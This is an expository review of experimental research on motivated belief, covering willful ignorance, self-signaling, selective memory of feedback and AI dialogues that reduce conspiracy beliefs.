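*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of players in the original experiment chose without looking. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the findings in a double-blind experiment, where fear of the experimenter's judgment should matter less. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined data from 6,531 participants in games of this kind and found that 40% avoided the information. People made the generous choice 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

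*Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models how not looking could protect a player's opinion of herself. In the model, people learn what they are like from their own choices. Suppose that 50 of 100 players are generous and 50 are selfish, and that all the selfish players and 20 distracted generous ones choose without looking. A selfish player who looked, saw a conflict and took the $6 would have to conclude that she was selfish. If she doesn't look, she has done the same as 69 other players, 20 of whom are generous, so she can still believe there is a 29% chance that she is generous.

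*Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes a person inferring her own character as though a later self looked back on the choice with imperfect recall. Grossman and Hua cite two of Grossman and van der Weele's findings in support of strategic ignorance. Some people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, and people readily looked at the information when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse.

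### How much avoidance is deliberate?

Players may also choose without looking because they are lazy, distracted or confused. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested these explanations with 6,421 people in six studies. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the player went to a second stranger. Players who wanted to feel fair could then look and choose the fair option without giving up any money, so they didn't need ignorance as an excuse.

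In the first study, 67% of people avoided the information when their own money was involved, and 54% still avoided it when it wasn't. Only the 13-point difference, about a fifth of the avoidance, seemed to come from a wish to protect their image. Across the studies, that share ranged from 14% to 34%.

Earlier researchers often compared the number of people who avoided the information with the number who chose selfishly when they knew the payments. That method would attribute 40% to 56% of the avoidance to image. But it counts every inattentive generous player as someone looking for an excuse. It also misses selfish players who would take the $6 anyway but would rather not know whom they hurt.

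Further conditions helped identify the other causes. In some, A and B paid the first recipient the same amount, so nobody had to trade one person's money against another's. In others, players could not choose an option until they had said whether they wanted to look.

| Who receives the money | Can interests conflict? | Must players first decide whether to look? | Share who did not look |
|---|---|---|---|
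| Player and a stranger | Yes | No | 62–73% |
| Two strangers | Yes | No | 41–56% |
| Player and a stranger | No | No | 44–47% |
| Two strangers | No | No | 43–45% |
| Player and a stranger | No | Yes | 25% |
| Two strangers | No | Yes | 20% |
| Player and a stranger | Yes | Yes | 21% |

Making players decide separately whether to look at the information cut avoidance by more than half in most comparisons, even among players who had no use for an excuse. Players who had to make that decision avoided the information about as often with a conflict of interest as without one, although these figures come from different studies. The players did care about the payments. When Exley and Kessler told them what each option paid, 97% chose the option that was better for both people whenever there was one.

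Players in the control condition might have been less attentive because they had no money at stake. To check, the researchers ran another condition in which the player received both payments. Avoidance was 55%, almost the same as the 56% in the two-stranger version of that study, so inattention from having no stake doesn't seem to explain the small effect of image.

All six studies found more avoidance when players' own money was at stake, though the evidence in one was weak, so the results don't disprove wilful ignorance. But as Grossman and Hua suggest, asking people to decide whether to look may itself weaken the excuse, because they can no longer say they never thought about it. A drop in avoidance after this change could therefore come from either less confusion or a weaker excuse. The control with two strangers separates these explanations better.

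*Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2021) introduces a questionnaire that measures how much people want information that could be unpleasant but useful. It covers health, personal finance and personal characteristics, such as how others see them. In studies with over 2,300 people, answers were stable over time and predicted real choices to obtain or avoid information. The same person could want information in one area and avoid it in another. General laziness would not easily produce that pattern, though people may also differ in how useful they expect each kind of information to be.

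### Uninformed but not biased

Someone who avoids information because of how it would make her feel can still hold an unbiased belief. Suppose 100 people each think it 60% likely that they finished in the top half, and 60 of them did. If they all refuse to see their results, 40 remain too confident and 60 not confident enough, but their average belief matches the share who finished in the top half. Refusing leaves their individual beliefs less accurate than if they had looked, without shifting those beliefs, on average, towards what they want to be true.

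The evidence that people at risk for Huntington's disease are optimistic about it comes from the probabilities they stated and the plans they made. The low rate of testing is not evidence of optimism by itself, because someone who correctly puts her risk at 50% may prefer living with uncertainty to taking a test that has a 50% chance of giving her terrible news.

A choice to avoid information also doesn't always reveal which belief a person would like to hold. Salonia (2025) explains why in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*. Under Bayes' rule, the posteriors a person expects to reach must average out to her prior. If Lena gains the same pleasure from every extra percentage point of confidence, the pleasure she expects from good news offsets the pain she expects from bad news, so she should be indifferent to learning her result even though she badly wants to be clever. If she isn't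 indifferent, either gains and losses in confidence affect her unequally, or she expects not to follow Bayes' rule.

Choices between kinds of news can show the first of these. Suppose Lena thinks a good outcome is 50% likely. One source of news has a 20% chance of raising her estimate to 90% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 40%. Another has a 20% chance of lowering it to 10% and an 80% chance of raising it to 60%. Her estimate stays at 50% on average with either source, but the first offers occasional excellent news and frequent mild disappointment. In *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023) offered people such choices about lotteries whose outcomes they could not change. People tended to prefer more information to less, and sources like the first to sources like the second. A Bayesian could have either preference and still hold unbiased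 beliefs.

Such preferences can cost people money when the information matters for a decision. In a doctoral thesis, Feiler found that about half of participants chose a source that might confirm what they wanted to be true, although another source would have earned them more on average.

Avoidance leads to bias when people misread the information they do receive. In Castagnetti and Schmacker's *Protecting the Ego* (2022), participants chose what kind of feedback they would get. They were less likely to pick the most informative kind when it concerned their IQ rank than when it concerned a random number, and many picked feedback in which bad news was less conspicuous. They also responded less to bad news in that form, so they remained overconfident on average. The same choice would not have biased their beliefs if they had known what the inconspicuous message meant and fully allowed for it.

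Salonia sketches an experiment that could separate the two problems. A person decides how much to give to someone else, without knowing how much of the gift will arrive. Before deciding, she can get a message with more information about this, and she can also commit in advance to a gift for each possible message. If she wants both the message and the commitment, she apparently trusts the information more than her future interpretation of it. This works only for people who foresee their own bias, which Babcock and Loewenstein's negotiators did not.

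## Changing one's behavior to get a good self-diagnosis

Someone who dreads a test result can refuse the test, or take it and influence the result. In self-signaling, a person acts to produce evidence of a trait she hopes to have, although the act can't give her the trait. Suppose Lena hears that clever people solve a certain kind of puzzle quickly. She skips her usual checking, finishes early and takes her speed as a sign that she is clever. This differs from avoiding evidence, as when a player protects her opinion of herself by not learning whom her choice hurts.

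### An arm in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether 38 undergraduates would change their behavior to get a good self-diagnosis. Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it, usually 30 or 40 seconds. They then rode an exercise bike and heard a short, made-up lecture on two types of heart, one associated with a long life and the other with heart disease and an early death. Half of the students heard that people with the healthy type can stand cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that such people can stand it for less time. Then everyone put an arm back in the water.

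Students who had learned that endurance was a good sign lasted an average of about 12 seconds longer than before. Those who had learned that it was a bad sign gave up about 8 seconds sooner. Dean's *Self-Deception In Psychology* reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they had changed their time on purpose, 29 of the 38 said no. Many of the nine who said yes claimed that the water had changed temperature.

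Most honest mistakes can't explain this result. Tiredness, practice or a numb arm should have moved both groups in the same direction. A student who misunderstood the lecture might have drawn the wrong conclusion about her heart, but she would have had no reason to endure more or less pain. The researchers also didn't need to know what anyone believed beforehand, because they assigned the theory and measured how many seconds each student endured the pain.

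In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide an election's winning margin. One theory let students imagine that if they voted, others who shared their views would vote too. More students said they would vote under that theory, although a single vote had the same effect on the result under both. This suggests that people also act to get good news about the world, though the students might have acted differently on election day.

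### Why a faked sign should stop working

In a model by Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, an action can benefit a person through its results and through what it reveals to her about herself. A simple version is

value of an action = value of its results + *v* × P(good trait | action)

where *v* is how much she would enjoy being certain that she has the trait. Suppose that, among people who have never heard of heart types, 75% of those with a healthy heart and 25% of those with a weak one last 45 seconds in the water. Lena thinks she is equally likely to have either. Lasting 45 seconds would therefore raise her probability of a healthy heart to 75%, and stopping early would lower it to 25%. If *v* is 10 and the extra pain costs her 2, holding out is worth −2 + 7.5, or 5.5, and stopping is worth 2.5. She holds out.

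This calculation leaves out the fact that Lena would have held out for the good news with either kind of heart. Lasting 45 seconds is therefore no evidence of which kind she has, and she should still put the chance of a healthy heart at 50%. If she realises this, holding out is worth only −2 + 5, or 3.

She may hold out even then, because stopping might still look like a bad sign, and holding out is worth 3 while stopping would be worth 2.5. She endures the pain without gaining any confidence. If she had never heard the theory, she could have stopped early and stayed at 50%, which would have been worth 5. Danica Mijović-Prelec and Drazen Prelec, who extended the model to self-deception in 2010, compare this behavior to a ritual, which a person may feel compelled to perform even though it doesn't affect what she believes.

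Self-signaling can also produce good evidence if the act is hard enough for people who lack the trait. If holding out for 45 seconds lowered Lena's utility by 12 with a weak heart and by 2 with a healthy one, she would hold out only with a healthy heart, because good news is worth at most 10 more to her than bad news. Lasting 45 seconds would then be a reliable sign that her heart is healthy.

A shift in behavior can show that a person wants a certain diagnosis without showing that she believes it, so researchers have to ask about the belief separately. In the cold-water experiment, Dean reports, about 60% of the students who denied changing their time on purpose thought they had the healthy heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. The model predicts this difference if the students who admitted it had realized they were changing their times to get a good diagnosis. But only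 nine students admitted it, and the gap would have nearly closed if three more of them had thought they had the healthy heart. Students who were already confident about their hearts may also have been less likely to suspect themselves of cheating.

### Room to misread one's own effort

Lena confuses an intervention with an observation. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer learns something about the patient, but not if she first warmed the thermometer on a lamp. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) proposed in *Self-deception requires vagueness* that people can treat their own interventions as observations only when the situation is imprecise enough to leave it unclear whether they intervened.

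"Self-Deception Requires Vagueness" (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) reports four experiments in which participants tracked dots on a screen. The experimenters told everyone to go as quickly as possible, but told some that going fast indicated above-average intelligence and others that it indicated below-average intelligence. Participants adjusted their speed to get the flattering diagnosis only when the feedback on their performance used vague terms rather than precise values. This fits the finding that people dismissed bad news about their IQ rank more easily when it came in a less explicit form, as an ellipsis on a grey sign.

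Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014) ran a close variant of their cold-water experiment and found that women changed how much pain they tolerated when tolerance supposedly predicted the future quality of their skin. But the women's ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. A woman who tries harder but reports trying less makes her endurance look like a physical trait. The same pattern appeared when participants searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance reflected their self-control. These results support the original finding with different traits and tasks, although they come from the team that proposed the explanation.

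### Obliging the researcher, or expecting the result

Participants might have changed their behavior to please the experimenter. The cover story in the cold-water study made this less likely. According to the Stanford University News Service, students thought the researchers were studying how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise. They could still have guessed from the lecture what the researchers hoped to see. The dot-tracking experiments are more convincing on this point, because participants who held back when speed was a bad sign were disobeying their instructions.

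A wish to impress an audience is harder to rule out. Wanting to look tough can't explain why students gave up sooner, but wanting to look healthy could explain why they shifted in whichever direction the lecture favored and then denied it. The women who misreported their effort might also have been trying to influence what the researchers thought of them. Researchers could test this by having someone else teach participants the theory, so that participants believed the person timing them had never heard of it. If participants still shifted, they would probably be doing so to convince themselves rather than to impress the researchers.

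Some people may change their behavior because they believe it really helps. Outside the laboratory they are often right, since someone who exercises to prove she is fit also becomes fitter. For this to explain the cold-water study, though, half of the students would have had to believe that taking an arm out of the water early improves the heart.

Expectation is a more serious alternative because it predicts shifts in opposite directions without involving a wish. Most young people have good reason to think their hearts are healthy. A student who thinks so, and hears that healthy hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, will expect the water to bother her less. That expectation may reduce the pain, so she lasts longer and honestly denies having tried to. This would be a form of confirmation bias that affects what she feels as well as how she interprets it.

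A neutral version of the theory could separate expectation from desire. The lecture might describe a common heart type and a rare one that are equally healthy, and say that people with the common type last longer after exercise. Students would expect to last longer but would have no reason to want to. If they shifted as much as the original students did, expectation alone could explain the result. The experiments on vague feedback offer some evidence against this explanation, since a participant who expects to be slow has no obvious reason to speed up when the feedback becomes precise. But a precise score may also correct a participant's honest misperception of their speed.

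### Whether self-deceivers secretly know

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied shifting on purpose believed their denial but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried to change their time. The philosopher Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that the shift was motivated but doesn't think the hidden belief is needed to explain it. In his view, a student's desire for a healthy heart and her belief that lasting longer would be a sign of one are enough to make her keep her arm in the water. She doesn't also have to believe, at any level, that she is trying to change her time. Mele compares her to a woman who enrolls in law school because she longs for her parents' love, but who sincerely thinks that she only wants to be a lawyer.

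The denial itself may be motivated. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that denial is easy when the task involves pain, because most people think they can't control how much pain they can stand. Mele adds that a student's wishes could bring this general belief to mind while drawing her attention away from signs that she was trying.

Psychologists have looked for physical signs of hidden knowledge. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices and found that those who failed to recognise their own voice still showed the skin responses that usually accompany recognition. Mele replies that the skin may react to a familiar sound before the person forms any belief about it, and points out that other researchers found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026) has the same difficulty. Participants who had received uncertain feedback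 about their performance showed skin responses resembling those of deception, and the researchers suggest that these participants may have been telling a partial lie or deceiving themselves.

If Mele is right, an experimenter who wants to identify a motivated belief doesn't have to prove that the person secretly knows the truth.

### Predictions that seem to come true

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's own experiment applied self-signaling to judgments. Participants in a contest predicted which category an item would fall into, then saw the item and classified it, and they earned money for accuracy. Their classifications shifted towards their earlier predictions. Suppose Lena predicts that the next item will be an A, but it looks slightly more like a B. Calling it an A lets her feel that she is on course to win, even though it can't make her prediction correct.

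Confirmation bias could cause the same drift, because someone who has just predicted A may be readier to see an A even if she has nothing to gain. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec found that the drift varied with the financial incentives, which a fixed habit of confirming one's expectations would not explain. Their design is still weaker on this point than that of the cold-water study, in which the researchers randomly assigned which behavior counted as good news.

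### Scoring well with the answers in view

People can also take credit for a result they know they had help with. In 2011, Chance and colleagues gave participants a test with the answers available on the page. These participants scored well, then predicted they would do about as well on a later test without answers. They overestimated themselves even when it was costly.

A follow-up in 2015, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, measured how long the overconfidence lasted. After a first test with an answer key, 36 participants took three more tests without one. They could look through the second test before making their predictions and see that it had no answers, but their predictions still exceeded their scores by 0.73 standard deviations. The gap fell to 0.35 on the third test and 0.20 on the fourth, the last of which could easily be chance. A control group that never had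 the answers showed no significant gap on any of the three tests.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception*, found the same thing in China. Participants who had seen answer hints predicted higher scores on the second test than a control group did, but performed no better, so the overprediction seems to be real. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019) uses the gap between predicted and actual scores as its measure of self-deception, which assumes that the error is motivated.

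The participants' overconfidence might be an honest mistake. Questions look easier once one has read the answers, so people may misjudge how much the answer key helped them. Suppose Lena gets 9 out of 10 with the key and would have got 5 without it. If she thinks the key gave her only two extra marks, she will predict 7 on the next test, whether or not she wants to believe she is clever. An honest error would also fade after a couple of disappointing scores, as the participants' overconfidence did.

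In the cold-water study, the researchers could reverse which behavior was flattering, and people changed direction, but the answer-key studies had no such reversal because a high score was always better. Researchers could instead show participants a stranger's score, tell them that the stranger had the answers, and ask them to predict how the stranger would do without the answers. If participants overestimated the stranger as much as themselves, the cause would probably be a general failure to allow for the answer key. If they overestimated mainly themselves, a motive would be more plausible, but only if they had read the same answers in both cases, because reading the answers makes the questions look easy.

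## Remembering good feedback better than bad

In the answer-key experiments, disappointing scores gradually corrected people's overconfidence. But people can forget feedback over time, so someone who responds properly to bad news today may be overconfident again next month.

Suppose 100 people each think there is a 50% chance that they finished in the top half, and half of them did. Each receives a message saying whether they did, which is right three times out of four. The 50 who get good news move to 75% and the 50 who get bad news move to 25%, so a researcher who asks them immediately finds an average of 50% and no bias. A month later, 20 of those who got bad news have forgotten it and gone back to 50%, which raises the average to 55%.

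If 20 of the people with good news had forgotten it too, the average would still be 50%. *Selective memory equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about learning from experience. Limited memory has no long-run effect if people are equally likely to recall every experience, but it can have a lasting effect if they recall some more readily than others.

### Beliefs at once and a month later

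In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave participants feedback on a test of cognitive ability and asked them, after different delays, how well they thought they had done. Some answered immediately or after 15 minutes, and others after a month. Good feedback still influenced beliefs after a month, but the effect of bad feedback faded. Participants recalled the feedback accurately straight afterwards, but a month later they remembered good feedback better than bad.

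A 15-minute wait was not enough to produce the difference. Zimmermann's estimated differences between immediate reports and those made after the wait were at most about two and a half points and smaller than their standard errors.

Ordinary forgetting should have weakened the effect of good news as well. Conservatism can't easily explain the result either, because a conservative person underreacts from the start, whereas these participants responded to bad news at first and then moved back toward their earlier beliefs.

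### Lost memories and suppressed ones

A person who can't report bad news may have lost the memory, or may still have it but avoid bringing it to mind. Researchers can distinguish the two by offering money for accurate recall. Suppose that, for a small payment, 80% of people with good news and 50% of people with bad news recall it correctly after a month. Another group is offered a much larger payment, but learns of it only when asked to recall the news. If 70% of those with bad news now recall it, some people in the first group had probably kept the memory without using it. If the share stays at 50%, the memory has probably gone. A bonus for judging a briefly flashed pattern can't provide this evidence, because the pattern may have left nothing to retrieve.

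Researchers also have to check whether the payment changes recall of good news. If that recall rises from 80% to 100%, the payment may simply have made everybody try harder.

Announcing the recall task before the feedback tests whether people can keep the memory when they have a reason to, since they can then repeat the result to themselves or write it down. Better recall after an announcement doesn't show that people who weren't told still had the memory. If an early announcement closes the gap between recall of good and bad feedback, but a payment for accurate recall offered only later doesn't, people probably neglect bad news soon after receiving it and then forget it.

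Zimmermann found that incentives for accurate beliefs reduced motivated reasoning. This is consistent with people setting aside a motive when accuracy matters more. But payment can also make people more candid about bad news they had remembered all along, so the reduction alone doesn't prove that they had suppressed the memory.

Trying harder may also change how memory works. *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections* (Maier and Quint, 2025) models a tendency to remember good news alongside a tendency to remember whatever resembles the current situation. In the model, people who make little effort can more easily use these resemblances to recall what suits them. A payment that increases effort could therefore weaken the bias without bringing back any suppressed memories.

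### Guessing what one has forgotten

Suppose 100 people receive good news and 100 receive bad news, and 40 in each group honestly forget which they received. All of them think they are fairly clever, so 60% of those who forget guess that the news was good. Among people with good news, 60 remember and 24 guess correctly, so 84% give the right answer. Among people with bad news, 60 remember and 16 guess correctly, so 76% give the right answer. Good news seems easier to remember, although people forget both kinds equally often.

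*'I would not have done that'*, by Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026), shows that such reconstruction is a real concern. In three experiments with 500 participants in total, people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses in games within minutes, even when accurate memories earned them money. They seemed to combine what they remembered deciding with what they thought they would have decided and what they would decide now. Knowing the right answer makes it easy to think one would have chosen it, which could produce flattering memories without any wish to feel clever.

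A control task can help rule out honest forgetting. Lena might learn how a stranger did and try to recall it a month later, the same delay as for her own result. Suppose people recall good news about themselves 20 percentage points more often than bad news, but good news about a stranger only 5 points more often. The extra 15 points suggest a motive, provided people began with the same confidence in the stranger as in themselves. If they began more confident in themselves, they would guess "good" more often for themselves when they had forgotten the result, and the gap would look motivated. Researchers can also ask about neutral items, such as the colour of the screen on which the message appeared. If people with bad news also remember those less well, they may have paid less attention to the whole session.

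### Successes that never happened

People can also remember good results that never happened. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020), in *Motivated False Memory*, tested this with 1,143 participants in Singapore and Beijing. Participants took a paid intelligence test of visual puzzles. Several months later, they saw six puzzles with the correct answers. Four were from the original test, and two were new but similar. For each one, participants said whether they had solved it, got it wrong, never seen it or couldn't remember. In Singapore, they earned one Singapore dollar for a correct memory, lost one for a false memory, and received nothing for "don't remember".

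Chew and colleagues found three kinds of flattering error. Participants forgot puzzles they had got wrong (amnesia), remembered solving puzzles they had got wrong (confabulation), and remembered solving puzzles they had never seen (delusion).

The payment scheme discouraged wild guesses, but it still rewarded informed ones. If Lena knows that she solved about 80% of the test, she expects to earn 60 cents by saying that she solved a puzzle she has forgotten. She might also guess that she solved a puzzle that is actually new. If she thinks it 60% likely that she has seen it, and 90% likely that she solved it if so, she puts the chance that she solved it at 54% and expects to earn 8 cents by claiming success. Seeing the correct answer could also make her feel that she must have found it.

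A correlation with present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, points more clearly to a motive. Participants with more present bias were more prone to delusion and confabulation. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory of motivation, such people most need inflated confidence to keep working. Yet amnesia, the main error in that theory, was not significantly correlated with present bias. Impatient people may also have answered more hastily, so the correlation doesn't establish why they invented successes.

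Chew and colleagues explain the difference by modelling how someone who knows how her memory distorts the past would interpret a blank. Suppose that in 100 situations, Lena fails a test 30 times, passes 20 times and takes no test 50 times. If she forgets every failure, she remembers no test in 80 situations, and only 30 of those blanks are forgotten failures. If she also invents a pass whenever she took no test, every blank is a forgotten failure, so forgetting no longer comforts her. The invented passes still help a little, because 20 of the 70 passes she remembers are real. The model predicts delusion when present bias is severe, but amnesia doesn't become steadily more likely as present bias increases. The researchers developed the model to explain their findings, so the fact that it fits them is only weak evidence for it.

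A randomised test would be more convincing. The Keynes Fund's *Recall distortion and choice behaviour* outlines a large experiment, with a representative sample of Americans, to test whether biased recall helps people overcome present bias.

### Managers who compete every quarter

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied people who received much more feedback than a typical laboratory participant. A chain of food and drink stores ranked its managers each quarter and paid bonuses that depended on rank. Managers received the complete ranking and discussed it with a superior. In the study, in late 2015, 239 managers could win about $22 by predicting which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in.

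The managers' predictions were too high 47% of the time and too low 17% of the time. This alone didn't rule out rational beliefs, just as people rating themselves better than average doesn't. Huffman and colleagues therefore used eight earlier quarters of results to estimate where each manager was most likely to finish. Of the 77 managers with enough past results, 48% predicted they would finish in a higher fifth than estimated, and 21% in a lower one. Managers with more experience were about as overconfident as the others, so inexperience can't easily explain the overconfidence.

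Managers also had to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had learned roughly two months earlier. They earned $1.50 if their answer was within ten places of their actual rank. Among all managers, 56% remembered a rank more than ten places too good and 24% one more than ten places too bad. The average error was over 30 places in the flattering direction. Managers at the very top couldn't err upwards, but they also made only small errors downwards, as they would if people distorted only unwelcome results. The results were similar without the bottom fifth, who had little room to make unflattering errors.

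Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely than the others to be overconfident relative to the statistical estimate. The standard error was 10 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Most alternative measures gave a similar result, and a model in which managers learn from their biased memories fitted the predictions better than one in which they remember correctly.

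But memory may not have caused the overconfidence. A manager who already thinks highly of herself and forgets her rank will guess a high one, and will also predict a high one next time. Huffman and colleagues controlled for past performance, but this can't remove differences in managers' opinions of themselves. They found that managers' memories were most accurate, and least biased towards flattering errors, for a measure that depended on a group of stores instead of a single manager's performance. This suggests that pride mattered, although managers may have found the group measure easier to remember for other reasons.

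The economist Conlon notes that people with biased expectations often have similarly biased beliefs about the past. For example, in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades, then looked up the real figures. They remembered the returns as higher than they were. Both this distortion and selective forgetting predicted overconfidence, so just reminding investors which trades they had made would probably not remove all of the bias.

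### Keeping the message but forgetting its reliability

Lena could remember the bad news but forget how reliable it was. Her "bottom half" message was right 75% of the time, so it should have lowered her estimated chance of being in the top half from 60% to 33%. If she later remembers it as right only 60% of the time, she will put her chance at 50%.

Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal tested this possibility in *The motivated memory of noise* (2025). They gave participants an imperfect message about their relative intelligence and repeated it at every stage so that nobody could forget it. In the second stage, they also reminded only some participants how informative the message was. People with negative messages remembered them as less informative when they had no reminder, and people without reminders kept a better opinion of themselves.

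Everyone still had the message in front of them, so the loss of the reminder explains the change better than a failure to notice bad news. But some of the change could also come from a sincere attempt to work out what they had forgotten. Someone who thinks she is clever and forgets how reliable a message was can reasonably infer from bad news that it was less reliable. Suppose Lena is 90% sure that she finished in the top half, and thinks her source is equally likely to be one that is right 75% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. A "bottom half" message should raise her probability that it is the 60% source from 50% to 58%.

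In further treatments, Hagenbach and colleagues made the messages so unreliable that a positive one was bad news. Participants tended to remember these positive messages as more informative than they were. If a message is right only 40% of the time, for example, hearing "top half" should lower Lena's estimate that she is in the top half from 60% to 50%. If she remembers the message as right 60% of the time, her estimate rises to 69%. A general tendency to remember messages as less reliable can't explain this result, because the error went in the other direction. Like the earlier error, it let participants think better of themselves.

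### Pleasant memories and repetition

A memory might also fade because a person never goes over it again. Lena may tell three friends about a good result and none about a bad one because the good result makes better conversation. A month later she may remember the good result more easily, even if she never tried to protect her opinion of herself.

This is hard to classify as either a motivated belief or an honest mistake, because her wish for a pleasant conversation affects what she repeats, and she then fails to allow for the repetition. Researchers could randomly assign some people to rehearse bad news. If that made bad news as memorable as good news, unequal rehearsal would be a plausible cause of the usual gap in memory, but researchers would still need to find out why people choose to rehearse pleasant events.

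Memory can also favour some events for reasons unrelated to comfort. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, studied gym members' memories of exercise and their beliefs about their self-control. People could overcount their gym visits even if they had no wish to seem disciplined, because a visit is a distinct event and an evening at home may leave nothing to remember. Success and failure are more alike in this respect in a test with right and wrong answers or a tournament with a published rank.

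Roy-Chowdhury, in *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, compared schoolchildren's recall of their grades after different delays. The spring survey took place about one month after the relevant grades, and the autumn survey three to five months after. Recall in the autumn was much less accurate and more biased towards good grades. Biased recall was also associated with overconfident predictions of the next grade.

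People have to guess more after a longer delay, so flattering errors could increase even without a motive. Roy-Chowdhury compared the same child at different times, which removes lasting differences between confident and modest children, but each child may still guess from a high opinion of herself. In a model fitted to the data, distorting a memory became easier as time passed, and children with low self-confidence had much less desire to inflate it. These children may therefore show little bias, and a group that includes many of them could hide a strong bias among the rest.

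### When researchers ask

In most experiments on asymmetric updating, participants report a new belief within minutes of each message, while they still remember it. These experiments can detect whether people give bad news too little weight, but not bias that comes from forgetting. Among the economics experiments that Drobner reviewed, Zimmermann's was the only one in which optimism appeared after a delay but not immediately. The three that found no asymmetry might also have found delayed optimism if they had brought participants back after a month.

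Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because some experiments found immediate asymmetries in opposite directions. Sawa and colleagues also found that some memory errors appear within minutes. During a month away from the laboratory, people's information may change as well as their memories, because they may receive exam results or praise at work that bear on the same belief.

An experiment could separate forgetting from other reasons beliefs change over time by randomly assigning people to report their beliefs immediately or a month later, and repeating the original feedback to half of the later group just before they answer. Suppose people who received bad news report 33% immediately, 48% after a month without the reminder, and 35% after a month with it. Forgetting would then explain most of the change. If the reminded group also reported 48%, they would have remembered the news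 but stopped believing it, or learned something else in the meantime. Running the same comparison with news about strangers would show how much of the forgetting depended on whose result it was.

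## What dialogues with AI systems show about motivated belief

A person who wants to keep a belief can often dismiss evidence because it doesn't address her reasons for holding it. An AI system can take away that excuse by answering whatever reasons she gives. Researchers have used such conversations to test a common view that people believe conspiracy theories out of group loyalty or to meet a psychological need, such as a wish for control or certainty. If that view is right, even well-chosen evidence should do little to change their minds.

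### A conversation about one's own theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had a three-round conversation with the model that lasted about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen group, the model tried to refute each participant's theory and their reasons for believing it. It discussed an unrelated topic with the rest. Everyone then rated the statement again.

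The unrelated conversation matters because the researchers kept only people whose first rating was at least 50. Some had probably given an unusually high rating by chance and would have given a lower one the second time anyway. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, their average belief had not changed significantly.

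The model's evidence seems to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In 2026, the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months. The figures given in points above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly. The political scientist Brendan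 Nyhan told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Facts, rapport and the identity of the speaker

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why the conversations worked by changing one feature at a time in two experiments, with 1,290 and 903 believers.

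| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| 1 | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
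| 2 | Nothing (standard dialogue) | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message replaced the dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | The AI discussed an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only withholding evidence clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. If people held these theories mainly for comfort, attention to their feelings might have worked better than facts. But this is a weak test, because the AI mostly acknowledged people's emotions and asked them to think of those affected, such as the victims of 9/11. Doing this would not replace the sense of control or certainty that a theory supposedly provides.

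The first experiment could not reliably detect differences from the standard dialogue smaller than six or seven points, so rapport or apparent neutrality may still help a little. When the AI stopped using evidence, it changed several things at once, including how often it cited sources and how precise its claims were.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues found that belief fell by a similar amount whether the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* concludes that chatbots succeed despite people's awareness that they are AI, not because of it. In pooled data from three experiments, Costello and colleagues found a larger effect among people with more general trust in AI, but the effect was still 10.7 points among those whose trust was one standard deviation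 below average.

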